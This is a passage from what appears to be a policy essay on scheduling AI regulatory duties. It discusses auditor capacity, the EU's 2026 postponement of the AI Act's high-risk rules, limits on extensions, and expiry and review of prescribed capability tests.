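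How long an audit takes is the least certain estimate, so the regulator should pay for a trial audit first. If the trial took 50% longer than expected, even staggered audits would need 32 auditors, two more than are available. The regulator would then know it needed to train more auditors, start with fewer developers or choose a later date.

A shortage of auditors needn't force a model off the market, although it could have done so with medical devices. The regulator could let a developer keep offering a model if the developer publishes a notice that the audit is pending, with the reason and the expected date. This would be a poor solution for a model that had just caused a serious incident, and that model's audit should go to the front of the queue.

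### The EU's postponement of high-risk duties

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems because technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules were delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for systems that are safety parts of regulated products. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, so the AI Office gained its powers over them on schedule.

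The case for delay is that companies can't follow standards that don't exist. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reports that Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, opposed delaying the AI Act in September 2025 but said the standards had to be ready in time for industry to know how to comply. Without them, each company would have to guess what the law required, and small companies could least afford to redo the work if they guessed wrong.

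But people whom an AI system rejects for a job or a loan will wait longer for the law's protection. Virkkunen herself had warned that delay could undermine legal certainty. The postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due. Cautious companies had probably done much of the work by then, while those that had held off in the hope of a delay saved money. If deadlines move whenever standards are late, the industry experts who help write the standards have less reason to finish on time.

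The case for delay is good for duties that depend on a standard, but weaker for duties such as registering a system in a public database, which companies could have begun on time. The Commission first proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards were available, and no later than the two new dates. The final law uses fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but may again fall before the standards are ready.

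### Changing a date without rewarding delay

A legislature can reduce this problem by listing in advance the facts that would justify a postponement. These might include a regulator's failure to publish a test six months before developers must run it, or a shortage of independent auditors. A developer's lack of preparation shouldn't be on the list. An official body outside the regulator, such as a national audit office, could certify the facts at least four months before the duty begins, so that everyone knows early whether it will be postponed.

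The postponement should cover only the part that isn't ready:

| What is late | What to postpone | What still starts on time |
|---|---|---|
| The common cyber test | The duty to use that test | An interim test, standard report fields and incident reports |
| Enough auditors | Audits for developers that can't get one | Frameworks, record-keeping and a notice that the audit is pending |
| Guidance on one report field | Penalties for that field | Publication of the field as the developer understands it |
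| The procedure for fines | Fines | All the duties, and requests for information |

Extra time should go only to developers that have tried to comply. As in the medical-device model, a developer might have to show that it asked several auditors by a set date and that none could take it on. The regulator could also reward developers that prepared, for example by giving them first choice of audit dates. The regulator should be able to extend the deadline for each duty only once, by at most six months, and any further delay should require new legislation. Otherwise companies will learn to expect more extensions, as small American companies did after the SEC's first one.

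A regulator may sometimes need to bring a date forward. If models reach a dangerous capability a year earlier than the legislature expected, a regulator that can only postpone dates will have to wait for a new law. The legislature could let the regulator advance duties that developers can already meet, provided it gives 90 days' notice and publishes its reasons. Prescribed tests would be poor candidates for this, because rushing an unfinished test could produce misleading results.

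Regular reviews let the regulator make these changes before a crisis forces it to. A yearly review suits frameworks and audits, but tests go out of date faster. METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and its standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. That figure will reach 30 hours in about five and a half months if it doubles every four months, or in about ten months if it doubles every seven, so six-monthly reviews would be reasonable for a test of this kind.

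Each prescribed test should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, unless the regulator renews it. It should expire sooner if it nears saturation, such as when several developers' models score above 90%. After a test expires, developers would still have a general duty to test for the danger. Until a replacement is ready, they would use the best available method and report its settings in full. The regulator should leave enough time before the old test expires to link its scores to those of the new one.
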